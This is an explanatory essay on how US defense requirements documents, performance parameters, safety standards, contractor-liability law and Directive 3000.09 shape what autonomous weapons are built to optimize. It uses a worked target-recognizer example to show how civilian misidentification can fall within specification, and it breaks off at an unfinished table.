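# How Requirements Language in Defense Procurement Shapes What Autonomous Weapons Are Built to Optimize

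## How a military need becomes a written requirement

United States policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Before engineers build such a weapon, officials write its requirements, which state what it must do or be, how testers will measure its performance and what will count as failure. Engineers design the weapon to meet these requirements, testers check it against them, and the buyer uses them to decide whether to accept it or send it back. In the United States, requirements come from the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

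Every kind of military equipment has requirements, even boots. They matter more for a weapon that picks its own targets, because software needs an explicit definition of a good result, whereas a soldier with a rifle can judge much of this from training and conscience. The quantity that engineers build software to maximize or minimize is called its objective function. Engineers rarely choose it freely, because they must follow requirements documents that other people signed, sometimes years earlier.

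### From a gap to a weapon

The process begins when a commander needs forces to do something they cannot do with their current equipment, such as find tanks at night. Officers in one of the military services describe this operational gap in a first paper, traditionally an initial capabilities document. If closing the gap requires new equipment rather than more training or different tactics, they then write a capability development document, which contains the performance figures. The service's requirements staff drafts both papers and one of its senior officers signs them, though until 2025 the most important ones also needed a joint council's approval. *JCIDS Rewired* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025), written by lawyers who follow defense procurement, calls this the first step in acquisition, which determines what everyone later in the process will buy or build.

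Engineers and contract specialists in a program office, led by a program manager, then turn the capability document into a technical specification and a solicitation. A solicitation is a public notice asking companies for information, proposals or prototypes. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to commit the government's money, issues the solicitation and later signs the contract with the winning company. That company's engineers write further specifications for subsystems and software, which few people outside the program see.

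In developmental testing, the program office and the company check whether the product meets its specification. In operational testing, a separate organization within the service has ordinary troops use the product under realistic conditions. It judges the product's operational effectiveness (whether it accomplishes its mission) and suitability (whether troops can use and sustain it in the field). Military lawyers review the weapon's legality along the way. An acquisition official approves production in quantity, and deliveries begin. The glossary of the department's procurement school, DAU (2021), defines acceptance as the moment when an authorized representative takes ownership of the goods for the government, as partial or complete performance of the contract. The representative checks the goods against the contract because it defines what the company owed.

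### What a requirement looks like

Suppose the Army wants a heat-sensing camera for an armed drone. One line of an invented capability document might read:

> The sensor shall detect a main battle tank at a range of 4 km (threshold) or 6 km (objective), by day and by night, with a probability of at least 0.90.

By convention, a "shall" statement creates an obligation that somebody will later verify, while "should" expresses a wish and "will" states a fact or intention. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value, and the objective is the value the buyer would like. This objective is different from the objective function in software. A camera that reaches 4.5 km passes if that meets the threshold, and the program manager can decide whether another kilometer is worth the money.

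The Army might go further and make detection range a key performance parameter (KPP), a performance measure judged so important that missing its minimum value can end a program. According to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page for procurement staff, a system that misses a KPP threshold loses its validation, the formal approval of the requirement. The miss also calls the system's military usefulness into question and may lead officials to reconsider the whole program. KPPs go into the capability document and again into the program's baseline, which records threshold and objective values for cost, schedule and performance, according to AcqNotes' *Dictionary*. The department has long required some KPPs for nearly every program.

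A measure of effectiveness describes how well the mission goes rather than how well the device performs. For this camera, it could be the share of enemy tanks crossing a valley that the unit finds in time to stop. Good device performance doesn't guarantee an effective mission, since a camera that detects tanks at 4 km on a test range may find very few in a valley full of trees.

The invented requirement sets no limit on how often a sensor may mistake a bus for a tank. Suppose sensor A mistakes 1 bus in 100 for a tank and sensor B mistakes 30 in 100. If each finds 90 tanks in 100, both comply. B may even look like the better product, because its makers can raise its detection rate by letting the software report a tank on weaker evidence, and the resulting increase in false reports does not appear in the figures.

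A competent drafter would probably see the problem and add a second line: "The sensor shall make no more than one false report per hour." B would also pass this test over an empty desert range, where there is nothing it could mistake for a tank. Over a road that carries 60 buses an hour, B would fail with about 18 false reports an hour, while A would pass with one every hour and forty minutes. Whether mistaking buses for tanks affects the result therefore depends on the separate text that sets the test conditions. The drafter most likely added the second line to save the operator's attention and the drone's missiles, so any protection for bus passengers would be incidental. A false report would not necessarily lead the drone to fire on a bus, since an operator, a second sensor or a commander's order may prevent it.

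### The end of JCIDS

Until 2025, under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the most important capability documents went through layers of review at the Joint Staff, the central military staff in the Pentagon. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then validated each document. Inside Government Contracts recounts that critics thought the system too slow and too rigid for a time when China and other rivals innovate quickly.

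On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the abolition of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). This returned requirements to the services after 22 years of joint control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The public copy of the order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated November 7, the day Hegseth gave a speech on procurement reform.

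The main change is that each service now decides its own requirements. As far as the law allows, the council must stop validating the services' requirements documents. A document qualifies as a joint requirement only if the vice chairman signs a memo that cites the legal basis and justifies the need. The Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments to settle it. The Joint Staff returns all other documents to the services without action.

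The council now ranks the Key Operational Problems facing the joint force each year instead of validating documents. The vice chairman and the deputy secretary co-chair a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, which takes topics from the top of the list and recommends funding for them from a reserve that starts with the fiscal 2027 budget. In exceptional cases, the board may also select an individual service's requirement for change or termination. Another new body, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, brings a version of each problem to companies, organizes experiments with their products and refines the requirements based on the results. The successor rules, called the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on January 15, 2026. They use the term "Joint Operational Problems", according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing from the military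 health system's research symposium (MHSRS).

This changes the order of events as well as their speed. In the textbook sequence, officers write the required figures first, and companies design products to meet them. Hegseth and Feinberg asked the services to allow "buy-before-build" and approaches that start from experiments. A company may then show a working product before any service has written the requirement, and the requirement may describe that product, including whatever its makers had already chosen to optimize. Companies have always lobbied over requirements, but the procedure now gives them an early role.

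The two men also wanted acquisition staff to have more freedom to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology. The requirements least likely to be traded away are those that a statute imposes or that someone has made a KPP. The limit on false reports in the sensor example could be traded away unless it had that status.

JCIDS was meant to make the services' equipment work together and to keep them from buying the same thing twice, not to protect civilians. Ending it removes readers from outside the sponsoring service who might have noticed a gap in the text. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quotes one service official asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

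### Speed as the rule

A second memo of November 7 renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing" (Covington, *From DAS to WAS*, 2025). In *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, Hastings (2026) highlighted the line "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle" for an industry audience. An earlier draft, which Breaking Defense (2025) obtained, also called for the department to put accountable decision makers as close as possible to the program and remove the layers above them.

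Hegseth went further on artificial intelligence in a memo of January 9, 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's study of how the services buy AI, summarizes its main provisions. A primary criterion in procurement is to be whether vendors can get their newest models into service within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive non-statutory requirements. "Requirements" here refers to administrative rules in general, more than performance figures, but the waiver power still matters for third parties because the board may be able to waive protections that rest only on department policy, though not those Congress has enacted. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "alignment" may mean agreement among offices as easily as the behavior of AI systems.

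Congress moved somewhat in the other direction in the defense authorization act of December 2025, which required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance and testing and principles for ethical use. Courtney doubts that the services can currently carry out both sets of orders. They routinely take three to six months or longer to approve new software for military networks, compared with the 30 days in the memo.

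Test policy is changing more slowly than requirements policy. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compared the department's rules with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the rules for the two acquisition routes that receive most of the money largely lacked these practices. As of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026, the Army planned to finish its own by the end of 2027, and new acquisition policies were due by January 2028. GAO's argument was about delay and cost, but it also applies to the bus. Testers who arrive after the contract mostly score the system against what is already written. If they read the draft requirement, they can ask about civilian traffic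 while the answer would add only one sentence.

### Users, intended targets and third parties

A weapon affects its users, its intended targets and third parties. The users are the troops who operate it and the commanders who order its use. The intended targets are enemy forces and equipment. Third parties are everyone else it affects, in practice mainly civilians.

Users influence requirements through officers of their own service, who write the documents, and through the Joint Staff, which under the new rules still collects and ranks the needs of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. But the connection between users and requirements is fairly loose. When GAO recommended formal agreements for getting continuous feedback from the people who will use a system under test, the Navy declined and proposed instead to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives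 to their working groups.

A weapon's intended targets influence its requirement, though they have no say in writing it. Intelligence analysts study their armor, radars and habits, and their findings shape the figures in the requirement, as with the main battle tank in the invented line. If an enemy builds a better tank, the Army may have to rewrite its requirement.

Third parties have neither. Hegseth and Feinberg's order names as participants the services, the Joint Staff, budget analysts, engineering and acquisition offices, service laboratories and industry. The word "civilian" does not appear in it. That proves little by itself, since the order concerns procedure and names hardly any specific dangers. The new alignment board's staff can call in officials with relevant expertise, so someone who works on civilian harm could attend, but nobody has to invite them. People who may speak for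 third parties work elsewhere in the department, among them its lawyers and the officials who apply Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

The law of war also protects third parties. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, such as verifying the target or choosing another weapon.

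These duties fall on whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack, and many officers and lawyers would say that those people should be the ones responsible for protecting civilians. People writing a specification cannot foresee which road will have buses on it, whereas a commander can look at the road or hold the weapon back. This is a serious argument, and for a rifle or an ordinary shell it may be close to sufficient. It is weaker for an autonomous weapon, because no operator has to intervene between activation and impact, and engineers prepared the judgments made in that interval beforehand, working from the documents they had. Does the wording of those documents change what engineers build the weapon to do to third parties?

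## How performance parameters define a weapon that is fit for purpose

Whether a weapon is fit for purpose depends partly on what the buyer counts as a good weapon. Contract lawyers call goods fit for purpose when they do the job the buyer needed them for. In the United States, this rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that governs most sales of goods. A seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose, and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods, implicitly promises that the goods will fit that purpose. For example, a buyer who tells a dealer that a pump must move seawater can hold the dealer to that promise if the pump rusts through in a month.

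This rule concerns the buyer's purpose. A neighbor whose cellar floods when the pump fails may also have a claim, but usually under tort law, which covers injuries between people who have no contract with each other. The seller also promises less when the buyer gives more detailed instructions. A buyer who hands over a complete drawing isn't relying on the seller's judgment, so a seller who builds to the drawing has generally met the contract even if the design was bad. The Supreme Court applied much the same idea to public works in United States v. Spearin (1918), holding that a builder who follows the government's plans is not responsible for defects in them. In the government's standard terms for commercial products, the contractor warrants that the goods are "fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract". Under that term, a weapon that finds tanks is fit for purpose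 if the contract describes its purpose as finding tanks.

### Effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality

To judge whether a weapon is fit for purpose, US military testers assess its operational effectiveness, which the Defense Department defines as "the overall ability of a system to accomplish a mission" when representative troops use it in the conditions and against the threats they expect to meet. The commander's purpose defines the mission and can include restraint. If a bomb destroys a rocket launcher and the clinic beside it, testers can fail it for destroying the clinic only if the written mission included sparing the clinic.

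Operational suitability is "the degree to which a system can be placed satisfactorily in field use". The official definition also lists reliability, transport, maintenance, training, safety and a dozen other considerations, nearly all of them concerns of the unit that uses the equipment. Survivability is the capability of a system and its crew to "avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment" and still carry out the mission. The federal law on live-fire testing puts primary emphasis on "potential user casualties".

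The same law defines realistic lethality testing as "firing the munition or missile concerned at appropriate targets configured for combat", for example an enemy tank loaded with fuel and ammunition. Lethality therefore measures damage to the intended target. Fragments that fly on into a house do not lower the figure, and a bigger warhead will often raise it. Analysts use blast and fragment data to build the tables that military staffs use to estimate collateral damage before a strike. These tables help a commander choose among weapons the department already owns, but they come too late to influence which weapon it buys.

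### The mandatory parameters

Under the old JCIDS rules, the service sponsoring a weapon chose most of its KPPs, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) lists four that were compulsory.

| Mandatory KPP | Official aim | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Force protection | Protect "occupants, users, or other personnel" from attack, harsh environments and crashes | Crews and people working near the system |
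| System survivability | Keep the system working through physical, cyber and electronic attack | The weapon and its mission |
| Sustainment | Have enough working units ready for tasking | Commanders |
| Energy | Balance the system's energy use against what the force can supply in combat | The force and its supply lines |

The last edition of the manual, from October 2021, kept force protection as a key performance parameter. The Department of Defense's *Defense Acquisition System / AAF / JCIDS* (2023), a guide for specialists who fit equipment to its users, includes a passage from that edition that calls for those specialists to contribute requirements for "personnel and system safety" to this parameter.

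Of the four, only force protection comes close to covering civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff extended it to "non-adversary personnel subjected to hostile actions", which could include an aid worker standing next to an armored truck when a roadside bomb goes off. They also ranked people above the mission, so they generally prefer a truck that has to stop while everyone in and around it survives to one that drives on while they die. AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter* similarly describes preventing hostile action against "friendly personnel, military and civilian".

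In all of these cases, the danger comes from the enemy. A family in a car that the weapon itself hits has not suffered a hostile action in this sense. The phrase "other personnel who may be adversely affected by the system" might be read to include them, but "personnel" normally means people who work for an organization, and the reviewers' checklist supports that narrower reading. Its five questions about whether protection is adequate against gunfire, lasers, chemical agents, heat, crashes and other dangers all concern "the occupants", and an uncrewed munition has none. The Joint Chiefs did expect a force protection KPP for unmanned systems that operate close to personnel, which would give a drafter some reason to consider the launch crew.

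No mandatory key performance parameter (KPP) limited the harm a weapon's own fire could do to civilians. A sponsor could add one voluntarily, and some programs have limited the share of submunitions that may fail to explode. But the rules for choosing KPPs made this hard, because the sponsor had to be able to affirm that the threshold value contributed to a significant improvement in warfighting capability, effectiveness or suitability, and that missing it should call the program's continued value into question. A limit on civilian harm therefore qualified if its drafter could show that it helped the force fight.

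Drafters were also advised to avoid absolute values such as "never" or "100 percent", because no finite amount of testing can prove them, and warned that probabilities are expensive to test because they need large samples. Both points are statistically sound, but together they discourage a drafter from writing either that a weapon shall never fire on a civilian vehicle or that it shall do so less than once in a thousand encounters.

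Even after a KPP was adopted, a review of a missed threshold could end in a lower threshold. The Joint Chiefs encouraged sponsors to ask for relief when a parameter drove up costs out of proportion to "the capability delivered to the operational user". Their example was a program that spends 15 percent of its budget on the last 3 percent of a threshold. Civilians are not operational users, so a reviewer who applied this test literally would give no weight to how much that last 3 percent benefited them.

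The four headings may still apply even though the Joint Force Requirements Process has replaced JCIDS. The Joint Chiefs described them as mandatory under federal law, and the secretary cannot repeal a statute by memo. Congress called for force protection and survivability parameters for crewed systems in the fiscal 2005 defense authorization act, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, but it added no parameter for civilians. Each service can now largely decide what to do with the finer wording, such as the concern for "non-adversary personnel".

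Operational testing must still assess effectiveness and suitability, because federal law defines it as a way to determine both "for use in combat by typical military users". The Air Force and Navy told GAO that they expected to finish revising their detailed test policies by the end of 2026 and 2027, respectively. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, still lists the JCIDS manual among the documents that the services must follow when they design safety and cyber survivability into autonomous weapons. It also requires appropriate testing for weapons that lack a survivability KPP, so a missing parameter does not excuse a service from testing.

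### A target recognizer that meets its specification

Suppose a service buys a target recognizer, software that picks out military vehicles in camera images. The specification has two lines. The software shall detect at least 95 percent of military vehicles, and its false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly labels as military, shall not exceed 2 percent. Both figures sound strict. Now put software that exactly meets them beside a road on which 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles pass in a day. On average, this happens:

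| | Declared a target | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| All vehicles | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

About two thirds of the declared targets (19.8 of 29.3) are civilian. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the supplier has delivered what the contract describes.

The result looks wrong because people tend to read a 2 percent false-alarm rate as meaning that 2 percent of the alarms are false. It means that 2 percent of civilian vehicles set off an alarm, and there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. The figure that would expose the problem is precision, the share of declared targets that really are military:

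> precision = (military vehicles × detection rate) ÷ (military vehicles × detection rate + civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate)

On this road it is 9.5 ÷ 29.3, or 32 percent.

A drafter who notices this might add a third requirement for a precision of at least 90 percent, but it would do little unless it also specified the mix of traffic. On a test range with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the same software would declare 475 true targets and 10 false ones, and pass easily with a precision of 98 percent. The requirement has to read something like "at least 90 percent of declared targets shall be military when 1 vehicle in 100 is military".

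To comply without detecting fewer military vehicles, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.11 percent, or 1 civilian vehicle in 940. Proving compliance would also cost much more. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 2 percent, testers need about 150 civilian vehicles to pass with no false alarms. To show the same for 0.11 percent, they need about 2,800. The Joint Chiefs' warning about probability measures concerned costs of this kind.

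The 95 percent detection threshold also rules out a cheaper remedy. Suppose engineers tune the recognizer so that it detects only 80 percent of military vehicles but mislabels just 0.1 percent of civilian ones. On the same road, it would label 8 military vehicles and 1 civilian vehicle as military. Many commanders might prefer that version, but it fails the specification. If the service has made detection a KPP, a supplier who offers it risks the whole program.

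The military could reasonably reply that measuring effectiveness properly would also protect civilians. A unit that fires ten missiles at the first ten declared targets will hit about three military vehicles, and an operational test that counted enemy vehicles destroyed per missile, on a road with ordinary traffic, would reveal that poor result. But this protection weakens as munitions get cheaper. The measure also treats a missile that lands in an empty field the same as one that hits a bus, since neither destroys a tank. To tell them apart, the requirement would need a count of the civilian vehicles themselves, for instance the number declared as targets for each military vehicle found, which is 2.1 in this example.

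With an autonomous weapon system, the only check left between a declared target and a casualty may be the commander's decision about where and when to switch the system on.

### What the safety standard counts as a mishap

Safety engineers work from another document, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. Under Directive 3000.09, the department applies it to the hardware and software of autonomous weapons. Engineers using the standard list a system's hazards, or conditions that could lead to a mishap. They grade each hazard by severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and by probability, from frequent to improbable, and use a matrix to turn the two grades into a risk level. Then they try to reduce the risk, preferably by designing the hazard out, then by adding guards and automatic cutoffs, then with warning devices, and as a last resort through procedures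 and training. The standard doesn't forbid any level of risk outright, but an official must accept whatever risk remains, and higher risks require more senior officials.

The more control software has, the more scrutiny it gets. The most demanding analysis and testing apply to software that could cause a catastrophic mishap by itself, with nobody able to intervene.

A mishap is defined as an event or series of events resulting in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property", or in damage to the environment. The word "unintentional" keeps the harm a weapon is meant to cause off the hazard list. Without it, every missile that killed an enemy crew would count as a mishap. A shell that explodes in the barrel is a mishap, and so is a drone that loses power and falls on a farmhouse, because the definition covers soldiers and civilians on any side.

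The drafters made one exception for planned harm, which covers harm to the environment but not to people who live near a target. Negative environmental impacts from planned events count as mishaps, so fuel that a crew dumps on purpose can go on the hazard list. This is probably because environmental law already requires the department to assess such effects.

The definition doesn't settle how to treat collateral damage. When a commander attacks a launcher expecting that two bystanders will probably die, nobody wants their deaths, but they are not accidental either. Safety engineers tend to leave the effects of a warhead that works as designed, on a target that somebody chose, to the commander and the military lawyers.

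The bus that the recognizer mistakes for a tank is a much clearer case. The passengers' deaths would be unintentional on any ordinary reading, and the definition does not require a malfunction. The department's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems listed firing on unintended targets among the mishaps designers should guard against. An engineer who entered misidentification as a hazard would have to rate its severity as catastrophic and, with 20 in every thousand civilian vehicles misidentified, its probability as frequent. Those ratings would put it in the worst cell of the matrix, and a senior acquisition official would have to sign for the risk personally.

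System safety can therefore catch hazards that the performance parameters allow, and its documents may be better suited to this than any others that apply before a weapon is fielded. But it works only if an engineer lists the hazard and estimates its probability on a road rather than a test range. An engineer who sees a 2 percent limit in the specification, and test results that meet it, could easily conclude that someone else has already dealt with the hazard.

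### The government contractor defense

The specification also affects what the families of those aboard can do after a crash. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, arguing in part that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000.

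The case reached the Supreme Court as Boyle v. United Technologies Corp. (1988). The justices held, five to four, that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show that the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

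Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the majority, started from the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design is such a decision because it often involves "the trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness". If juries applying state law could make manufacturers pay for that choice, they would in effect overrule the officers who made it, and manufacturers would raise their prices to cover the risk or decline to build the design.

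Boyle was a Marine, but the defense also covers claims by civilians, as Scalia intended. The lower court had relied on an older doctrine that stops service members from suing the government over injuries in service. Scalia rejected that basis partly because it was too narrow to stop, for example, a civilian from suing the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise.

In the recognizer's case, a family could argue that software with a 2 percent false-alarm rate was dangerously defective for use near a busy road. The supplier could reply that officials approved the 2 percent figure, that the software met it in testing, and that the supplier hid nothing. If a court accepts this reply, the supplier can defeat the family's claim with the same figure the software had to meet for acceptance.

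A supplier's legal protection depends heavily on how precisely the contract is drafted. Scalia gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the manner of construction. A state could still require the maker to include a safety feature, because nothing in the contract conflicts with it. By the same logic, a contract that gave only the detection rate would leave the supplier exposed to liability, since no official would have chosen how often the software may mistake a bus for a tank. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to want a false-alarm figure in writing, even a bad one, as long as officials have seriously considered it.

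The case for the defense is strongest when the government actually weighed the danger. It would be odd to punish a company for building what it was told to build, particularly if officials had rejected a safer version as too heavy or too slow. The warning condition also gives suppliers a reason to report dangers they might otherwise keep quiet about for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

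Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered bills to protect contractors and never passed one, so the Court was giving companies an immunity that the legislature had withheld. He also thought the rule would leave injured people without a remedy, because they cannot sue the government over the same design choice. The rule has a further weakness with software, because courts have generally read the third condition as covering only what the supplier actually knew, not what it should have found out. A supplier that never tests its recognizer on civilian traffic therefore has no alarming results to disclose.

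Relatives of civilians killed in combat face a higher barrier to suing. On July 3, 1988, six days after the Boyle decision, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defense system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in Koohi v. United States (1992), relying on another exception in the Tort Claims Act, for the military's combatant activities in wartime. The judges reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorized force is directed, even by mistake, and they applied the same reasoning to the manufacturers.

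In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the Fluor Corporation at a US base in Afghanistan set off a bomb that killed 5 people and wounded 17, according to the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Winston Hencely, one of the wounded, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains that the justices had to decide whether to extend Boyle, through the combatant activities exception, to a contractor that had breached its contract and violated military orders. In April 2026 they refused by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that state law does not conflict with federal law where the government neither required nor authorized the act in question, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme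 Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* concludes that Boyle applies only where the government directed the contractor to perform the act at issue in the claim.

Hencely makes it harder for a contractor to avoid a lawsuit on the grounds that the harm happened in war, and this makes the wording of the specification more important. If the approved limit for mislabeling civilian vehicles is 2 percent, a supplier whose recognizer mislabels 3 percent has delivered something the government did not authorize and may now have to defend itself in court, while a supplier that meets the limit can still cite the government's approval.

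## What Directive 3000.09 counts as a failure

A recognizer can meet its specification and still mistake buses for tanks. Directive 3000.09 separately sets rules for how the services design, test, approve and use weapons that pick their own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current text in January 2023. One of its purposes is to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which makes it one of the few documents in the process that starts from harm to the wrong people. How far it protects them depends on two glossary entries, one of which gives "minimize" an unusual meaning.

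### Which weapons it covers

The directive applies from design through combat, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a tank the gunner picked is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tanks it finds is autonomous, because a person chose only the type of target and the software selects the individual tanks. The Department of Defense clarified this distinction in 2023 by defining a specific target group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

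The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber weapons. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon system, which probably leaves out most of the software that analysts use to draw up target lists. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the policy binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work either, according to Breaking Defense. That work includes early laboratory projects and field experiments, where engineers may already be deciding what the software will look for.

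### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so even a prototype needs the second review before a service can use it in war. If later changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment take the weapon outside its earlier approval, it needs both reviews again.

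A working group prepares the file for these officials and is meant to help them consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". Its members come from the department's policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and from the Joint Staff. No seat is reserved for a specialist in civilian harm, although the lawyers or policy staff could raise the subject.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

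- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too large for people to handle
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

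"Operator-supervised" means a person can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Defensive weapons of this kind can still kill the wrong people. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot missile launchers fired in error in 2003.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, does not require the attack to be fast or large. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and could fight a tank formation it happened to meet, provided it did not target people. But enemy tanks usually have people inside, and a cannon designed to attack only vehicles can also hit an occupied bus by mistake.

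In cases of urgent military need, any reviewing official may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

Outsiders cannot tell how much effect the review process has. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That could mean no program had met the criteria for review or, as Breaking Defense noted, that those that did had received waivers. After the directive was revised, the department stopped disclosing even that much and declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon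 reviews* (2023).

An exemption or a waiver removes only the senior review of a weapon. The services must still test the weapon realistically and design it to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The definition of failure therefore applies to far more weapons than the three officials review.

### What it means to minimize failure

The department defines failure as a "degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, operator mistakes and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A missile fooled by a decoy has failed under this definition.

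The recognizer that mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones is harder to classify. Its specification allows that error rate, so when it labels a bus as a tank, it is arguably performing as designed. But it is not performing as intended, because the commander who switched it on wanted it to attack tanks. Since the definition joins "intended" and "designed" with "or", a tester could argue that failing either test is enough. A supplier would probably reply that "intended" refers to the functions in the specification, and the glossary does not rule out that reading.

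The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 added a sentence explaining what minimizing failure requires. Engineers must make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they do not have to reach "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This addresses a sensible worry that an engineer who took "minimize" literally would have to build a weapon that never fires.

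However, there was another way to avoid that absurd result. Let R be a design's risk of unintended engagements and M its mission performance. Let m be the performance the mission needs and a the acceptable level of risk. The duty could then take any of these forms:

The literal objective is to make R as small as possible. The constrained objective is to do so while keeping M ≥ m. Under Directive 3000.09, the objective is to choose any design with R ≤ a and M ≥ m.

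The constrained version also permits a weapon that fires, but it requires engineers to reduce risk as far as the mission allows. Under the directive's version, they can stop at a, even if a safer design would accomplish the mission equally well. The two versions would be equivalent if an official decided that no avoidable risk is acceptable, but the directive does not require that decision.

In the earlier road example, one tuning of the recognizer detects 95 percent of military vehicles and mislabels about 20 civilian vehicles a day, while the other detects 80 percent and mislabels about 1. If the mission calls for finding at least 75 percent of the military vehicles and officials accept an error rate of 2 percent, the constrained duty would force engineers to choose the second tuning, while the directive would let them deliver either. If the mission calls for 95 percent, even the constrained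 duty rules out the second tuning.

The directive gives no number for acceptable risk. But it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so the department has an office that could set one. The directive doesn't say what happens when no design can satisfy both conditions. Someone must then either accept more risk or require less of the weapon.

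Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the new sentence on different grounds. It wants governments to prohibit weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control, and it thinks "never engaging targets" may be exactly the right level of risk for those weapons. The directive's drafters, however, were writing rules for weapons that the department might decide to field, and such rules cannot work if the only way to comply is never to fire.

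### Harm within the limits

An unintended engagement happens when a weapon uses force against people or things that its commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The definition also includes collateral damage, but only at "unacceptable levels" beyond those consistent with the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when and how troops may use force.

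The table applies both glossary entries to an invented weapon that a commander has activated to destroy enemy tanks in a valley.

| Outcome | Unintended engagement? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
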